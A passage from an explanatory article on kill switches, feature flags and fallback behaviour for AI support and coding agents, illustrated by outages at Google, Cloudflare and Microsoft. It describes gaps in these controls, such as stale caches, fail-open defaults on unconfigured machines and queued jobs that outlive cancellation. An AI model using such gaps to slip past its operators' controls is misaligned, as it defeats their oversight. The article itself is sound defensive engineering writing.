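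Changes reach phones much more slowly. MobileConfig, Meta's system for mobile apps, relies on polling because the apps are often not running and rarely need a new setting immediately. When a user opens an app, it fetches settings in the background if four hours have passed since the last fetch. Meanwhile it uses cached settings, because waiting for new ones would add about 2.5 seconds to the startup time of Meta's largest app.

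Guo and colleagues report that a median of 99.7 percent of the values read by the Android version of that app matched the server's. But a value that nobody has changed counts as a match, so this figure doesn't show how quickly a new value arrives. To measure that, they changed a setting that the app reads as soon as it starts. 26 percent of reads returned the new value after 4 hours, and 85 percent did after 24 hours.

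Part of the delay comes from a guarantee called repeatable reads. Once the app has read a setting, it gets the same value until the session ends, even if the phone has received a newer one. This prevents a button from changing colour in front of the user. The guarantee also limits Meta's emergency push, which sends urgent changes straight to phones. In the same experiment, emergency push raised the figures only to 40 percent after 4 hours and 92 percent after 24, because apps kept using the old value until they restarted. Forcing a restart should bring the figure close to 100 percent almost at once. Guo and colleagues inferred this from the design and tests on their own devices, because they were unwilling to restart the app on real users' phones for an experiment.

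Meta built emergency push after a mistake in 2016, when a developer set the maximum number of comments in an app to 0 instead of 25. Engineers quickly corrected the value on the server, but most phones took more than a day to apply it. With emergency push, an engineer can choose whether the app waits for its next restart, uses the new value at its next read, restarts when the user switches away, or restarts immediately. An agent's kill switch needs a similar option, because a new value has no effect while the harness keeps using the old one.

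### How many calls get past a kill switch

Suppose that a company has 10,000 agent sessions open, each making 4 tool calls a minute. Together they make 40,000 calls a minute, or about 667 a second. The number of calls that get through after an operator turns off a tool is roughly this rate multiplied by the average wait:

| How the change arrives | Average wait | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Push, counting only distribution to servers | 4.5 seconds | 3,000 |
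| Push, including commit and fetch | 14.5 seconds | About 9,700 |
| Polling every 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 20,000 |
| Flags read only at session start, with 20 minutes left on average | 20 minutes | 800,000 |
| Hourly polling, in sessions that stay open all day | 30 minutes | 1,200,000 |

If one call in a hundred is a fraudulent refund of 40 euros, the company loses another 1,200 euros in the first case, 8,000 with 60-second polling, and 320,000 if the harness reads flags only at the start of a session.

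Other delays can matter more than the choice between push and polling. A 10-minute canary test would let another 400,000 calls through, so a kill switch needs a faster route than ordinary changes. If nobody notices the fraud for 15 minutes, the agents make 600,000 calls before the operator uses the switch. Once delivery takes seconds, a better alarm would probably prevent more calls than faster delivery.

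The company can also check the flag at the tool gateway. Then only the gateway's servers need the change, and they refuse the next call even from a session that read its flags 20 minutes ago. This could reduce 800,000 calls to a few thousand without altering the sessions.

Some work may be impossible to stop from either the harness or the gateway. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who successfully cancels an agent's task, revokes its credential and sees its process exit. But the agent has already queued a job in another service, which can still run it. In their tests, scheduled work went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew its authority centrally. Two runs that also placed a barrier where the work took effect blocked it.

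Zhu and Wang propose that the operator's system report one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause anything, it still can, or the evidence is incomplete. A timeout counts as incomplete evidence. A dashboard for the refund flag could follow the same rule by showing "off" only after every gateway server and job queue has confirmed the change.

### A stable view or an immediate stop

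Repeatable reads are useful for agents too, since changing the tools partway through a task can confuse the model and raise the cost. But a refund flag that stays on until the session ends is a poor kill switch, because switching it off doesn't stop refunds in sessions already under way.

The conflict is easier to manage if the harness treats grants and withdrawals differently. A new capability can wait until the next task, since the agent was already working without it. A withdrawn capability should disappear at the next call, except where stopping halfway would do more harm than finishing. The agent can then lose capabilities during a task but can gain them only between tasks.

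During a long task, an agent still has permissions after it has finished using them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) studies this problem in coding agents, where a permission granted for one subtask can remain after that subtask ends. The support agent needs customer records to find an order, but not while it reads a courier's web page. A harness could therefore revoke some permissions when the step that needed them ends.

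Turning off a capability doesn't remove what the agent has already got with it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access to a data source can block future reads, but information already stored by the workflow needs separate controls. If the shop turns off "read customer records" after the agent has looked up an address, the address remains in the conversation and the agent can still email it. An operator dealing with a leak may have to turn off email as well.

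### Calls that change meaning while they wait

A changed setting can also alter the effect of a call that the model has already made. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) demonstrates this with a tool that creates GitHub repositories. If a call doesn't specify whether the repository is private, version 1.4 of the tool makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public.

Suppose the model receives version 1.4's description and correctly omits the setting because the user wants a private repository. While the call waits for human approval, an operator rolls back to version 1.3. The same call now creates a public repository, although neither the model nor the approver made a mistake. Kim and Kang confirmed this difference by running the released versions and recording the resulting requests. They also tested a complete agent with an invented tool, changing the tool's default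 recipient while calls waited for approval. All 12 waiting calls went to the new recipient, even though the agent's software had received a notice that the tools had changed.

A flag can cause the same problem without a new release. Suppose the shop's refund tool refunds only the damaged item when a call gives no amount, and an employee approves such a call for a 40-euro lamp. If a flag changes the default to the whole order before the call runs, the shop might refund 400 euros.

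Kim and Kang's remedy is to record the conditions under which the model formed the call. For flags, this means publishing the settings as signed, immutable snapshots, each identified by a hash of its contents. The harness records the current snapshot when the model makes the call. Before the tool acts, the server running the tool must prove that it is using the same snapshot. If the old version of the tool is no longer available, a replacement can run the call only if the harness recorded that replacement as acceptable at the start. Otherwise the gateway refuses the call, and the model has to make a new one.

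The rule has a simple mathematical form. Let A(t) be the set of tool versions that may carry out a particular call at time t, and A(0) the set recorded when the model made it. For any later time t₂ and earlier time t₁:

A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A(0)

An operator can remove versions from the set while the call is waiting, but cannot add any, so snapshots are compatible with a kill switch. Kim and Kang describe two deadlines for a withdrawal. In the simpler design, the withdrawal must arrive before the gateway admits the call. In the stricter design, which is justified for refunds, a final check immediately before the effect can still stop an admitted call.

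Kim and Kang compared policies using six calls. Three explicitly asked for a private repository, and three omitted the setting. Kim and Kang then withdrew version 1.4 and made version 1.3 the replacement. A policy that required the exact original version stopped all six calls. A policy that always allowed the replacement completed all six, but three of them requested public repositories. Kim and Kang's own method completed the three calls that explicitly asked for a private repository and stopped the other three.

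This protection covers only the settings that the operator lists as relevant, so a forgotten flag could still change what a call does. Kim and Kang's experiments included servers with mismatched configurations, but they did not test their design rule for flags on a live flag platform. The checks took less than a millisecond on one machine and about 10 milliseconds across three. With 32 requests at a time, the three-machine system handled about 63 percent as many requests as an unprotected one. The shop could accept this slowdown for refunds, which are few and costly to get wrong, but might not want it for every web page the agent reads.

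### Fail open, fail closed or fail stale

Kim and Kang's gateway stops running calls if it cannot reach its records. It fails closed, meaning it refuses an action when it cannot read a setting. A system that fails open allows the action, and one that fails stale keeps using the last known good value.

Failing open is risky for a flag with targeting rules because it bypasses those rules. If the shop is testing automated email on 1 percent of accounts and the harness fails open, email becomes available to every account, including those that have opted out. Failing closed can also cause widespread trouble, since an outage at the flag platform would turn off refunds in every session at once and send all the cases to staff.

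After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare adopted a policy in 2026 of failing stale where possible. If a service cannot read a new configuration, it keeps the old one. If it has no old one, it fails open or closed, depending on what engineers have chosen for that case. They ask whether running with reduced functionality is better than not running at all. For example, with no usable configuration, Cloudflare's bot detection system would let customers' traffic through, because Cloudflare considers some undetected bots better than unreachable websites.

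Failing stale is a good first choice for most of an agent's flags, since they seldom change during a brief loss of contact. It is less suitable for a kill switch, because if an operator turns refunds off while a server is out of contact with the platform, that server keeps them on. An attacker who could block the connection could also keep refunds on.

The operator can limit this risk by giving each cached value an expiry time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for every capability an agent has. A controller renews the capability at intervals, and a sub-agent's copy cannot outlast the one it came from. If the controller stops renewing the capability, it expires even if no command reaches the agent. MobileConfig has a milder version that lets an app block startup when its settings are older than a chosen age, but Meta's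 apps leave it off by default and rely on emergency push.

Expiry makes the fallback values in the code important, but operators may seldom see them in use. MobileConfig once treated a large number of emergency changes on a phone as a sign of damaged storage and reset every setting to its default. Guo and colleagues report that this worked for years, until Meta ran a drill in 2021 that turned off many features at once. The number of changes passed the threshold, and many phones discarded all their settings. Shutting down several of an agent's tools during an attack could trigger a similar safeguard, so operators should test their kill switches together as well as individually.

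### What coding agents do when settings are missing

Companies can centrally restrict what Claude Code may do on their developers' machines. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the program fetches these restrictions when it starts and checks for changes every hour. Most updates apply to sessions already running. A session making 4 tool calls a minute would make about 120 more, on average, before it received a new restriction.

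If the fetch at startup fails, Claude Code normally fails stale, using the settings from its last successful fetch. However, it withholds some cached values, such as network proxies and login credentials, until the server confirms them, so that an old or altered copy cannot redirect the fetch itself. On a machine that has never fetched the settings, Claude Code fails open. It warns the user and runs without the server's restrictions, although any restrictions the company has installed on the machine still apply. Even when the connection works, a first session may run briefly before the server's restrictions arrive.

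A company can choose a stricter rule that makes Claude Code exit if it cannot fetch fresh settings at startup. Anthropic can also require a business customer's settings before a session starts. Companies that route Claude Code through their own gateway get the strict behaviour at startup by default, but a failed hourly refresh does not stop a session already running.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar gap in its documented behaviour. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that Codex uses a valid cached copy of a company's requirements if it has one, otherwise tries several times to fetch them, and continues without them if that fails. But OpenAI's engineers had already changed the command-line version to fail closed in February, so a company should test the version it uses by disconnecting a new machine from the network and starting the program.

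These defaults suit a developer who wants to keep working during a network failure, but they work less well for a refund agent, because a new server with no cache would start with no restrictions from the platform.

### Defaults for the support agent

The shop should choose a fallback for each capability according to the harm of wrongly allowing it and the cost of wrongly refusing it. The following limits are illustrative:

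| Flag | Use an old value for | After that | Result for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies | A day | Allow | An employee checks the draft as usual |
| Read customer records | An hour | Refuse | An employee looks up the order |
| Read web pages | An hour | Refuse | The agent sends no tracking update |
| Send email | Five minutes | Refuse | The reply waits for an employee |
| Issue refunds | Two minutes | Refuse | The case joins the staff queue |

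Drafting can fail open because a person reviews every draft. Refunds have the shortest limit because the money may be hard to recover. The limit still has to be longer than the polling interval, or one late response would turn refunds off. With 60-second polling, a two-minute limit allows for a missed poll. If the larger company, with 10,000 sessions, lost contact completely just as the operator turned off a tool, up to 80,000 further calls would go through.

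A flag that turns on a safeguard needs the opposite fallback from one that turns on a capability. Suppose `require_refund_approval` makes a person confirm each refund. Its fallback should be `true`, because the usual `false` would remove the approval step whenever the harness could not read the flag. The harness also should not use an old "off" value for this flag longer than it would use an old "on" value for the flag that allows refunds. A spending limit needs a fallback too, such as a low fixed ceiling, because treating a missing number as "no limit" would be worse than refusing all refunds.

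Claude Code makes this distinction for many settings. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that if Claude Code cannot interpret a setting that turns on a restriction in the sandbox where it runs commands, it treats the restriction as on. If an unreadable setting would loosen the sandbox, Claude Code treats that setting as off. If it cannot read a company's list of forbidden actions, it also ignores the company's list of permitted ones, so the permissions never apply without the accompanying prohibitions. The shop could do the same by withholding refunds and email whenever it cannot read their approval rules.

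A stricter-looking value can be less safe. Claude Code has a setting that disables all hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a session. Claude Code ignores an invalid value for this setting, because a company may use hooks for its own checks, and disabling hooks would remove those checks.

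## Why do configuration changes cause large outages?

Operators want a kill switch to reach every server within seconds. A faulty setting sent by the same route reaches them all just as fast, before anyone can see what it did to the first few. Large companies guard against breakdowns by running many copies of a service in different places, which works well as long as the copies fail independently. But the copies usually share their configuration, so a setting that crashes one will probably crash the others too.

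This happened at Google once and at Cloudflare twice in 2025. An even longer outage at Microsoft in November 2026 came instead from a defect in code that was several months old, and feature flags were little help against it.

### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Google Cloud sells computing and storage, which customers' programs use by sending it requests. A program called Service Control checks each request, for example to see whether the customer has used up a quota. On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed around the world. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report.

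The trouble began on 29 May, when Google added a new kind of quota check. The new code had a bug that would crash the whole program if a policy had blank fields. Engineers released the code region by region and saw no problems, because the check ran only when a policy called for it, and no policy did yet. The gradual rollout therefore never tested the new check.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google manages quotas globally, so it copied the change to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

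The bad data spread within seconds, faster than Google could respond, though its response was quick by most standards. Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. As a precaution, the programmers had included a kill switch, which Google calls a red button, with the new code. It was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the start of the incident, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes.

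The restart then caused a second problem in the larger regions, where so many copies of Service Control started at once that they overloaded the database they all read. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random, increasing time between attempts, but Service Control had no such delay. Engineers had to limit restarts in us-central1, where recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some Google products took longer. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* puts the whole disruption at about seven hours and lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected.

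GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) describes the outage as a customer experienced it. GitLab hosts software projects and runs in three of Google's zones, so it can normally steer traffic away from a failing one. This time all three failed equally. Staff couldn't open a support case because Google's console was down, and their own measurements were incomplete because they were stored with Google. The company handbook, which contains the procedures for contacting Google in an emergency, was also offline for a while. Similarly, if the kill switch for an agent's tools runs on the same cloud as the agent, both may fail together.

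According to Google's report, a feature flag would have exposed the bug before it reached customers, because engineers turn on a flag for internal projects first and then region by region. This is plausible, but turning on the flag would have had no visible effect until some policy used the new check. If engineers had finished the rollout in those two weeks without such a policy, the flag would have been on everywhere when the blank fields arrived. To find the bug, they needed to turn on the flag and test a policy of the new kind, preferably a badly formed one.

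### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management module scores each request on how likely it is to come from an automated program. The scoring model uses a list of traits, and Cloudflare sends a new list to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with attackers.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC that day. The change made additional tables visible to the query that builds the list. The query selected columns by table name without specifying the database, so it began to return duplicates. The list normally had about 60 traits, and the software that read it had set aside memory for 200. The duplicates pushed the list over 200. The software had no code to handle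 that error, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw an error page.

Engineers took a long time to find the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad list when it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one when it ran on an old part. During a gradual rollout, engineers can normally diagnose a problem by comparing the servers that have the change with those that don't. Here they couldn't, because the whole network received whichever list came out last. The engineers suspected an attack, especially because their status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

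The first errors reached customers at 11:28. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause, and by 14:30 they had replaced it with an older version and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic. The old version did not crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, which meant a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors. Wrong values can do more damage than a crash if nobody notices them. Suppose the shop's refund tool used a fraud score on which zero meant "no risk". The same fault would make every claim look honest, and the agent would keep paying refunds without any error message.

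Many of Cloudflare's customers could not respond by changing their own settings, because the dashboard's login page depended on another Cloudflare service that was failing. Anyone who wasn't already logged in was locked out for much of the outage.

Prince's list of repairs includes adding more global kill switches. One for Bot Management would have helped, since most websites can run without bot scores for a few hours. But if the engineers had waited to use it until 13:37, when they were confident of the cause, it would have shortened the three-hour main outage by at most 53 minutes. To shorten it further, they would have had to switch off modules they only suspected and see whether the errors stopped.

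### A kill switch that set off an outage

On 5 December, 17 days later, Cloudflare's engineers used an existing kill switch, and it took down a large part of the network. According to Cloudflare (2025), they were protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To inspect larger requests, they began raising the amount of each request that the firewall holds in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They made this change gradually.

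During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They did this through the global configuration system, which sends changes to all servers within seconds instead of rolling them out gradually.

The tool relied on a firewall rule whose action was "execute", meaning that the firewall should go and run another list of rules. Engineers had used the kill switch on other rules in several earlier incidents, but never on one of these. The firewall skipped the rule correctly. Then it reached a later piece of code that worked roughly like this:

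```
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = results_from_the_other_list
```

Because the firewall had skipped the rule, it had never created `rule.execute`, so the program had nowhere to put the results and stopped with an error. The mistake had been in the code for years but did no harm until someone switched off an "execute" rule.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts prompted Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. Nearly every request to the affected websites failed for about 25 minutes. These websites belonged to customers who were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. Those customers account for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

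The engineers had followed their written procedure, but the change expected to affect customers went out slowly, while the one expected to have no effect on them went everywhere at once. If the second change had gone to 1 percent of servers first, with a five-minute wait, only about 0.3 percent of Cloudflare's traffic would have failed at that stage, and the alerts might well have caught the problem before it spread.

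The newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have this bug. Rust requires programmers to account for a value that may be missing. In November, though, the newer proxy was the one that crashed. Rust had required its programmers to specify what should happen if the list was too long, and they had in effect told the program to stop. A stricter language prevents some of these mistakes, but programmers still have to choose a sensible fallback.

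The shop could make the December mistake with its agent. Suppose its staff have often turned off email and web browsing but have never turned off refunds. At the end of each conversation, the harness adds up the refunds issued, using a record it creates when it loads the refund tool. The first time an operator turns refunds off, the record is missing and the harness crashes. Turning refunds off stops the fraud, but the crash also stops every other conversation. A successful test of one capability's kill switch is therefore weak evidence that another's will work.

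### The July defect in Microsoft's email

Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organisations. Users reach it through gateway servers that also carry traffic for other Microsoft products. In July 2026, Microsoft installed a Windows fix made specifically for these servers. The fix had a defect involving a lock, a mechanism that lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. Under heavy load, tasks piled up waiting for the lock until a server ran out of processing power and memory.

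The pile-up was worse on machines with more processor cores, because more tasks competed for the lock at once. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, Microsoft missed the problem because it had run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

In November, about 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved automatically to the gateway that Exchange was using. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated fault, but its final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. The final report adds that all these conditions, even combined with peak North American traffic, were within the normal range and would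 not have caused a disruption without the defect.

On 12 November, during the busiest hours in the United States, Microsoft's gateway servers began to lock up. The system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses data from internet providers to trace the collapse. Exchange traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, then within 20 minutes in London, Brazil and India. An hour after the collapse began, Exchange traffic was down 84 percent. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure in one region from spreading, but the partitions did not stop this one.

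Microsoft says the outage began at 16:20 UTC and ended at 16:10 the next day, 23 hours and 50 minutes later. For many users it was somewhat shorter. Infoblox's data show the collapse at 17:35 and the first recovery at about 11:20 the next morning. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports nearly 18 hours without normal email in his own organisation.

Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who publicly explained the outage, wrote that the company's usual tools of rollback, feature flags and "flighting" (Microsoft's term for releasing software to a few users at a time) could not quickly reverse the change because the defect was several months old. These tools can fail on an old defect for several reasons, any of which could explain Microsoft's difficulty. Programmers often delete a release flag and the old code once a launch has succeeded, which leaves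 nothing to switch back to. If the old code is still there, newer code may no longer work with it. Restoring all of July's software would also undo every repair made since, including security fixes.

A recent change is much easier to undo. When Microsoft 365 service degraded in North America in July 2026, Microsoft fixed it for the vast majority of users by reversing a recent networking change, according to the University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026).

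In November, engineers had to write a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that they began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. Waiting traffic then overloaded servers as soon as they restarted. Phones and email programs kept trying to reconnect, and Infoblox measured connection attempts at up to 68 percent above normal while responses were about 73 percent below normal.

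Researchers call this a metastable failure. The backlog keeps the system down after the original fault has gone, so turning off the faulty feature doesn't end the failure. Agents could create a backlog too, because a harness may retry failed tool calls automatically. If the company with 10,000 open sessions lost its payment system, and a quarter of those sessions each retried a refund every 15 seconds, the payment system would receive 10,000 calls a minute when it came back. The harness should space out its retries, and the tool gateway should limit how many it lets through.

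The outage also weakened some of Microsoft's security checks. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) describes problems with a service that checks links in emails. When a check failed, some users could skip it and open the link, depending on their organisation's policy, so the check could in effect fail open.

### Slow code and fast data

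In Google's outage and both of Cloudflare's, the code that failed had been on the servers for some time, and engineers had reason to think it worked. Then new data or a new setting arrived everywhere at once and made the servers run that code in a way they never had before.

A gradual rollout tests code only with the data that exists at the time. If the shop runs a new tool gateway on 1 percent of its servers for a week, it learns how the gateway behaves with that week's refund rules. A month later, an employee might add the first rule in a new currency, and that rule would go to every server immediately, even though the rollout never tested one like it.

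The programs also did too few checks on data from inside the company. Programmers usually write code to reject malformed requests from outside, but they are more likely to assume that a file from their own database will have the right length and no blanks. Prince's list of repairs includes checking Cloudflare's own configuration files as strictly as data from users. Such checks matter more once agents can edit settings, as Cloudflare envisages for its flag service, because a language model may then have written the value that the gateway reads.

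The Exchange outage had less in common with the others. Production servers again met conditions that the tests had left out, but these were more processor cores and a heavier load, and the outage did not require anyone to send out a bad setting.

| Outage | Time for the fault to spread | Time until a fix began to go out | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Seconds | About 25 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes for Service Control, longer for some products |
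| Cloudflare, November | Minutes, with a new file every five minutes | About 3 hours | About 5 hours 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December | About 1 minute | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Exchange Online | Under 2 hours | 15 hours | 23 hours 50 minutes |

Fast delivery caused much of the harm in December, but it also let Cloudflare undo the change within a minute of engineers deciding to. Google was in a worse position because its bad data spread much faster than its kill switch did.

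Returning to an earlier, working configuration can take hours. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration disrupted Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that routes web traffic. Microsoft blocked further changes and sent out the last good version, as CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes. Recovery still took most of the day. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) explains that Microsoft reloaded the servers gradually so that returning traffic would not overload them.

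### Defects that a kill switch cannot reach

A kill switch is useful only if the service can run without whatever it turns off. Google could do without its new quota check, so the red button worked. Microsoft's faulty code was in its gateway servers. Teams and several other products could switch to a different route, but Exchange had too much traffic to do so. Turning off the gateway would have cut off email, just as the defect did.

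The shop's refund flag is like the red button, since staff can handle refunds while it is off. But suppose a change to the harness in July introduced a defect in the code that attaches a customer's account number to each tool call. Nobody notices until November, when the shop is busy, two conversations overlap, and the agent reads one customer's records while writing to another. None of the flags would restore the version of the harness from before the July change. The shop could turn off all five capabilities to protect its customers, but the agent would then have nothing to do.

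For defects like this, the shop needs a way to serve customers without the faulty component. It could keep an older version of the harness working and regularly send some traffic through it, or have enough trained staff to take over for a day. Both are expensive, and an older harness may have its own problems, such as tool definitions that no longer match the payment system. The cost is probably easier to justify for an agent that moves money than for one that only drafts replies.

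### How often is configuration to blame?

Configuration played a direct part in three of these four outages, but they are well-known examples and are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Companies tend to publish detailed reports on outages that many people noticed, so they are likely to report on a bad setting that reaches every server but usually not on a code bug that engineers catch on the first 1 percent of servers. Gradual code releases keep many code failures small, which may make configuration look worse by comparison. People also retell the most dramatic stories, such as the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012, far more often than ordinary ones.

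BleepingComputer reported that a faulty update to Microsoft's central configuration service, which its engineers use to change settings for particular customers or users, started a five-hour worldwide outage of Microsoft 365. A physical fault, a 3-millisecond drop in voltage, set off a longer Google outage in the Netherlands in July 2026. Backup power and cooling failed, the temperature in the data hall reached 44 degrees, and services were interrupted for almost 15 hours. Google Cloud (2026) counts only a few dozen affected customers for two of the three services involved. The damage stayed in one zone, as one would expect of a physical fault, whereas the blank policy fields had reached every region.

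Configuration could cause most outages even if each configuration change were safer than a code change, because settings may change far more often than code. Suppose a company changed settings 15 times as often as code, as Meta's app developers do, and configuration caused three quarters of its outages and code the rest. Configuration would cause three times as many outages as code, but from 15 times as many changes, so each configuration change would be a fifth as likely as a code change to cause an outage.

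Any count also depends on how the analyst assigns blame. One analyst could blame the Google outage on code, because the program lacked error handling, and another on configuration, because the policy had blank fields. The Exchange outage could count as a code defect, a testing failure or a capacity shortage. A useful comparison would need a company's complete incident log, including failures too small to publish, as well as the number of changes of each kind and a rule for classifying causes that the company set beforehand.

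## Can configuration be managed as strictly as code?

Facebook attributed 16 percent of its high-impact incidents over three months to configuration, according to *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, Continuous Delivery 2.0's summary of the company's 2015 paper. Obvious mistakes such as typos made up 42 percent of the configuration errors behind those incidents (Xu, Jin and colleagues, *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, 2016). In another 22 percent of cases, a valid setting triggered a bug in the code (Xu and Legunsen, *Configuration Testing*, 2019). The remaining third or so were harder to foresee, such as settings that overloaded a service.

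These errors got through even though Facebook already treated configuration as code. Its engineers write short programs, and a compiler turns them into the settings files that servers read. Facebook stores both in version control. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* lists four safeguards. The compiler checks each new value against rules that developers have written, and another engineer reviews the change. If the change affects the website's front end, automated tests run in a sandbox. A canary test then applies the change to a small share of live servers and checks for harm before the rollout continues.

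### What each safeguard catches

Suppose an employee of the shop tries to raise the agent's refund ceiling from 50 to 100 euros by typing "100 euros". A typed schema that declares the ceiling to be a number rejects this before it reaches any server. MobileConfig also generates code from its schemas, so a programmer who treats a number as text finds the mistake when she builds the app. Guo and colleagues point out that apps using Google's Firebase look up settings by name, so the same mistake can appear while the app is running.

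If the employee enters 10000, the value has the correct type, but a validator can reject it with a rule such as "between 0 and 500". Validators catch only mistakes that somebody has anticipated. Xu and Legunsen cite studies in which 46 to 62 percent of harmful misconfigurations were "legal", meaning the values satisfied the rules but made the program do the wrong thing.

If the payment system counted in cents, the ceiling would be one of these, because the value 100 would pass both checks but limit refunds to one euro. A colleague who knows the payment system might notice during review, but Facebook's typos suggest that reviewers miss a lot. Sun, Cheng and colleagues say in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (2020) that, in their experience with hundreds of incidents, trivial mistakes are rare where companies enforce review and validation. But Facebook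 enforced both, and trivial mistakes still made up two fifths of its errors.

An automated test could find the cents error by attempting a 60-euro refund under the new ceiling. Ordinary software tests often wouldn't find it, because programmers write sample values into them instead of the values about to go live. Sun and colleagues converted existing tests from five cloud systems to run with the real values, and the converted tests detected 62 of 64 failures that had happened in practice. In one, an operator turned on authorization checks in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. This made the program run code with an unknown bug, which did no harm until somebody refreshed a queue. No validator could have caught the problem, because the new value was valid. However, the failures in the study were already known, and the five systems came with thousands of tests to convert,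 while a shop's harness may have very few.

Even the correct value can have unwelcome effects. With a higher ceiling, the agent might start offering refunds where it used to suggest an exchange, and this may show up only with live customers. Canary tests are meant to catch such effects. At Facebook, a document called a canary spec lists which servers receive the change, what to measure and which results count as a failure. The test might begin with 20 servers and continue with a cluster of thousands, stopping if people there click noticeably less than people on servers with the old setting. If the test fails, the tool restores the old setting automatically.

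Canary tests have gaps too. A computer scientist reviewing *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* asked whether they would catch a fault that builds up slowly, such as a memory leak, or one that harms a different service. People can also overrule the tests. One Facebook engineer ignored a failed canary test, and his change caused crashes. Automatic rollback can restore the 50-euro ceiling but cannot recover money the agent has already paid out.

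A Facebook engineer's article in ACM Queue recommends alerting the operator when a program rejects a new setting and keeps the old one. Otherwise, an employee who tried to lower a limit may believe the change took effect.

An audit log records who changed what and when. It doesn't prevent faults by itself, but it makes them easier to trace, which matters when many changes go out together. In Meta Tech Podcast's *Configurations* (2026), two Meta engineers describe batches of at least a few hundred changes. Finding the bad change by splitting a batch and testing the parts used to take 8 to 10 hours or more. Meta now uses AI to pick perhaps five likely causes, and engineers test those first. The shop should also record the current flag values with every refund, so that it can list the customers affected by a mistake.

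### Why small canaries failed on phones

MobileConfig tests every change on users in two stages. It first gives the new value to a random 0.5 percent of users and compares them with another 0.5 percent for 30 minutes. If important measurements get worse, it reverts the change. Otherwise it gives the new value to half of all users for four hours and compares them with the other half.

In one month, MobileConfig ran 81,014 canary tests and caught 15 bugs, all in the second stage. Guo and colleagues give two reasons why the smaller first stage missed them. Meta's apps run on thousands of types of phone, so a bug may affect only a few models, and only a small fraction of users may open a particular feature during the test. One developer was running an experiment on a very small group of Android users. The first stage sampled 0.5 percent of that group and found nothing. The second stage, with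 100 times as many people, revealed about 3,000 crashes. Another change used slightly more memory, which crashed the app only on the cheapest phones.

These figures show that a large canary finds rare bugs by exposing many people to them, but not how many bugs got past both stages. Meta can accept that exposure for a crash, since the user can reopen the app. If the shop tested refunds by giving them to half of its customers, it would already have launched the feature.

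A small canary of refunds has the opposite problem. At 500 refunds a day, a ten-minute test on 1 percent of accounts has about a 3 percent chance of including a single refund. If a fault affects one refund in 100, the shop needs about 300 refunds for a 95 percent chance of encountering it. That would take two months at 1 percent of accounts and six days at 10 percent. The shop would learn more per refund if an employee checked each one during the trial, because a person can recognise a bad decision that crash counts and complaint rates would not reveal.

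### Extending canary tests across Meta

More than 99 percent of Meta's services read settings through Configerator. Many share the same settings, so it is hard to know which services a change might break. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, by a Meta engineer, describes how the company dealt with this problem.

At first, engineers tested a change by hand, overriding the setting on one machine and watching its measurements. Meta then built AutoCanary, which ran the tests automatically but relied on each service's owners to list the settings that could affect it. These lists were hard to get right because a service may use a shared library that reads its own settings, so Meta began recording which settings each server actually read. When someone edits a setting, AutoCanary now finds the services that use it and tests the ones that are enrolled. A campaign doubled the number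 of services covered, and AutoCanary came to protect more than 80 percent of those whose failure could cause a large incident.

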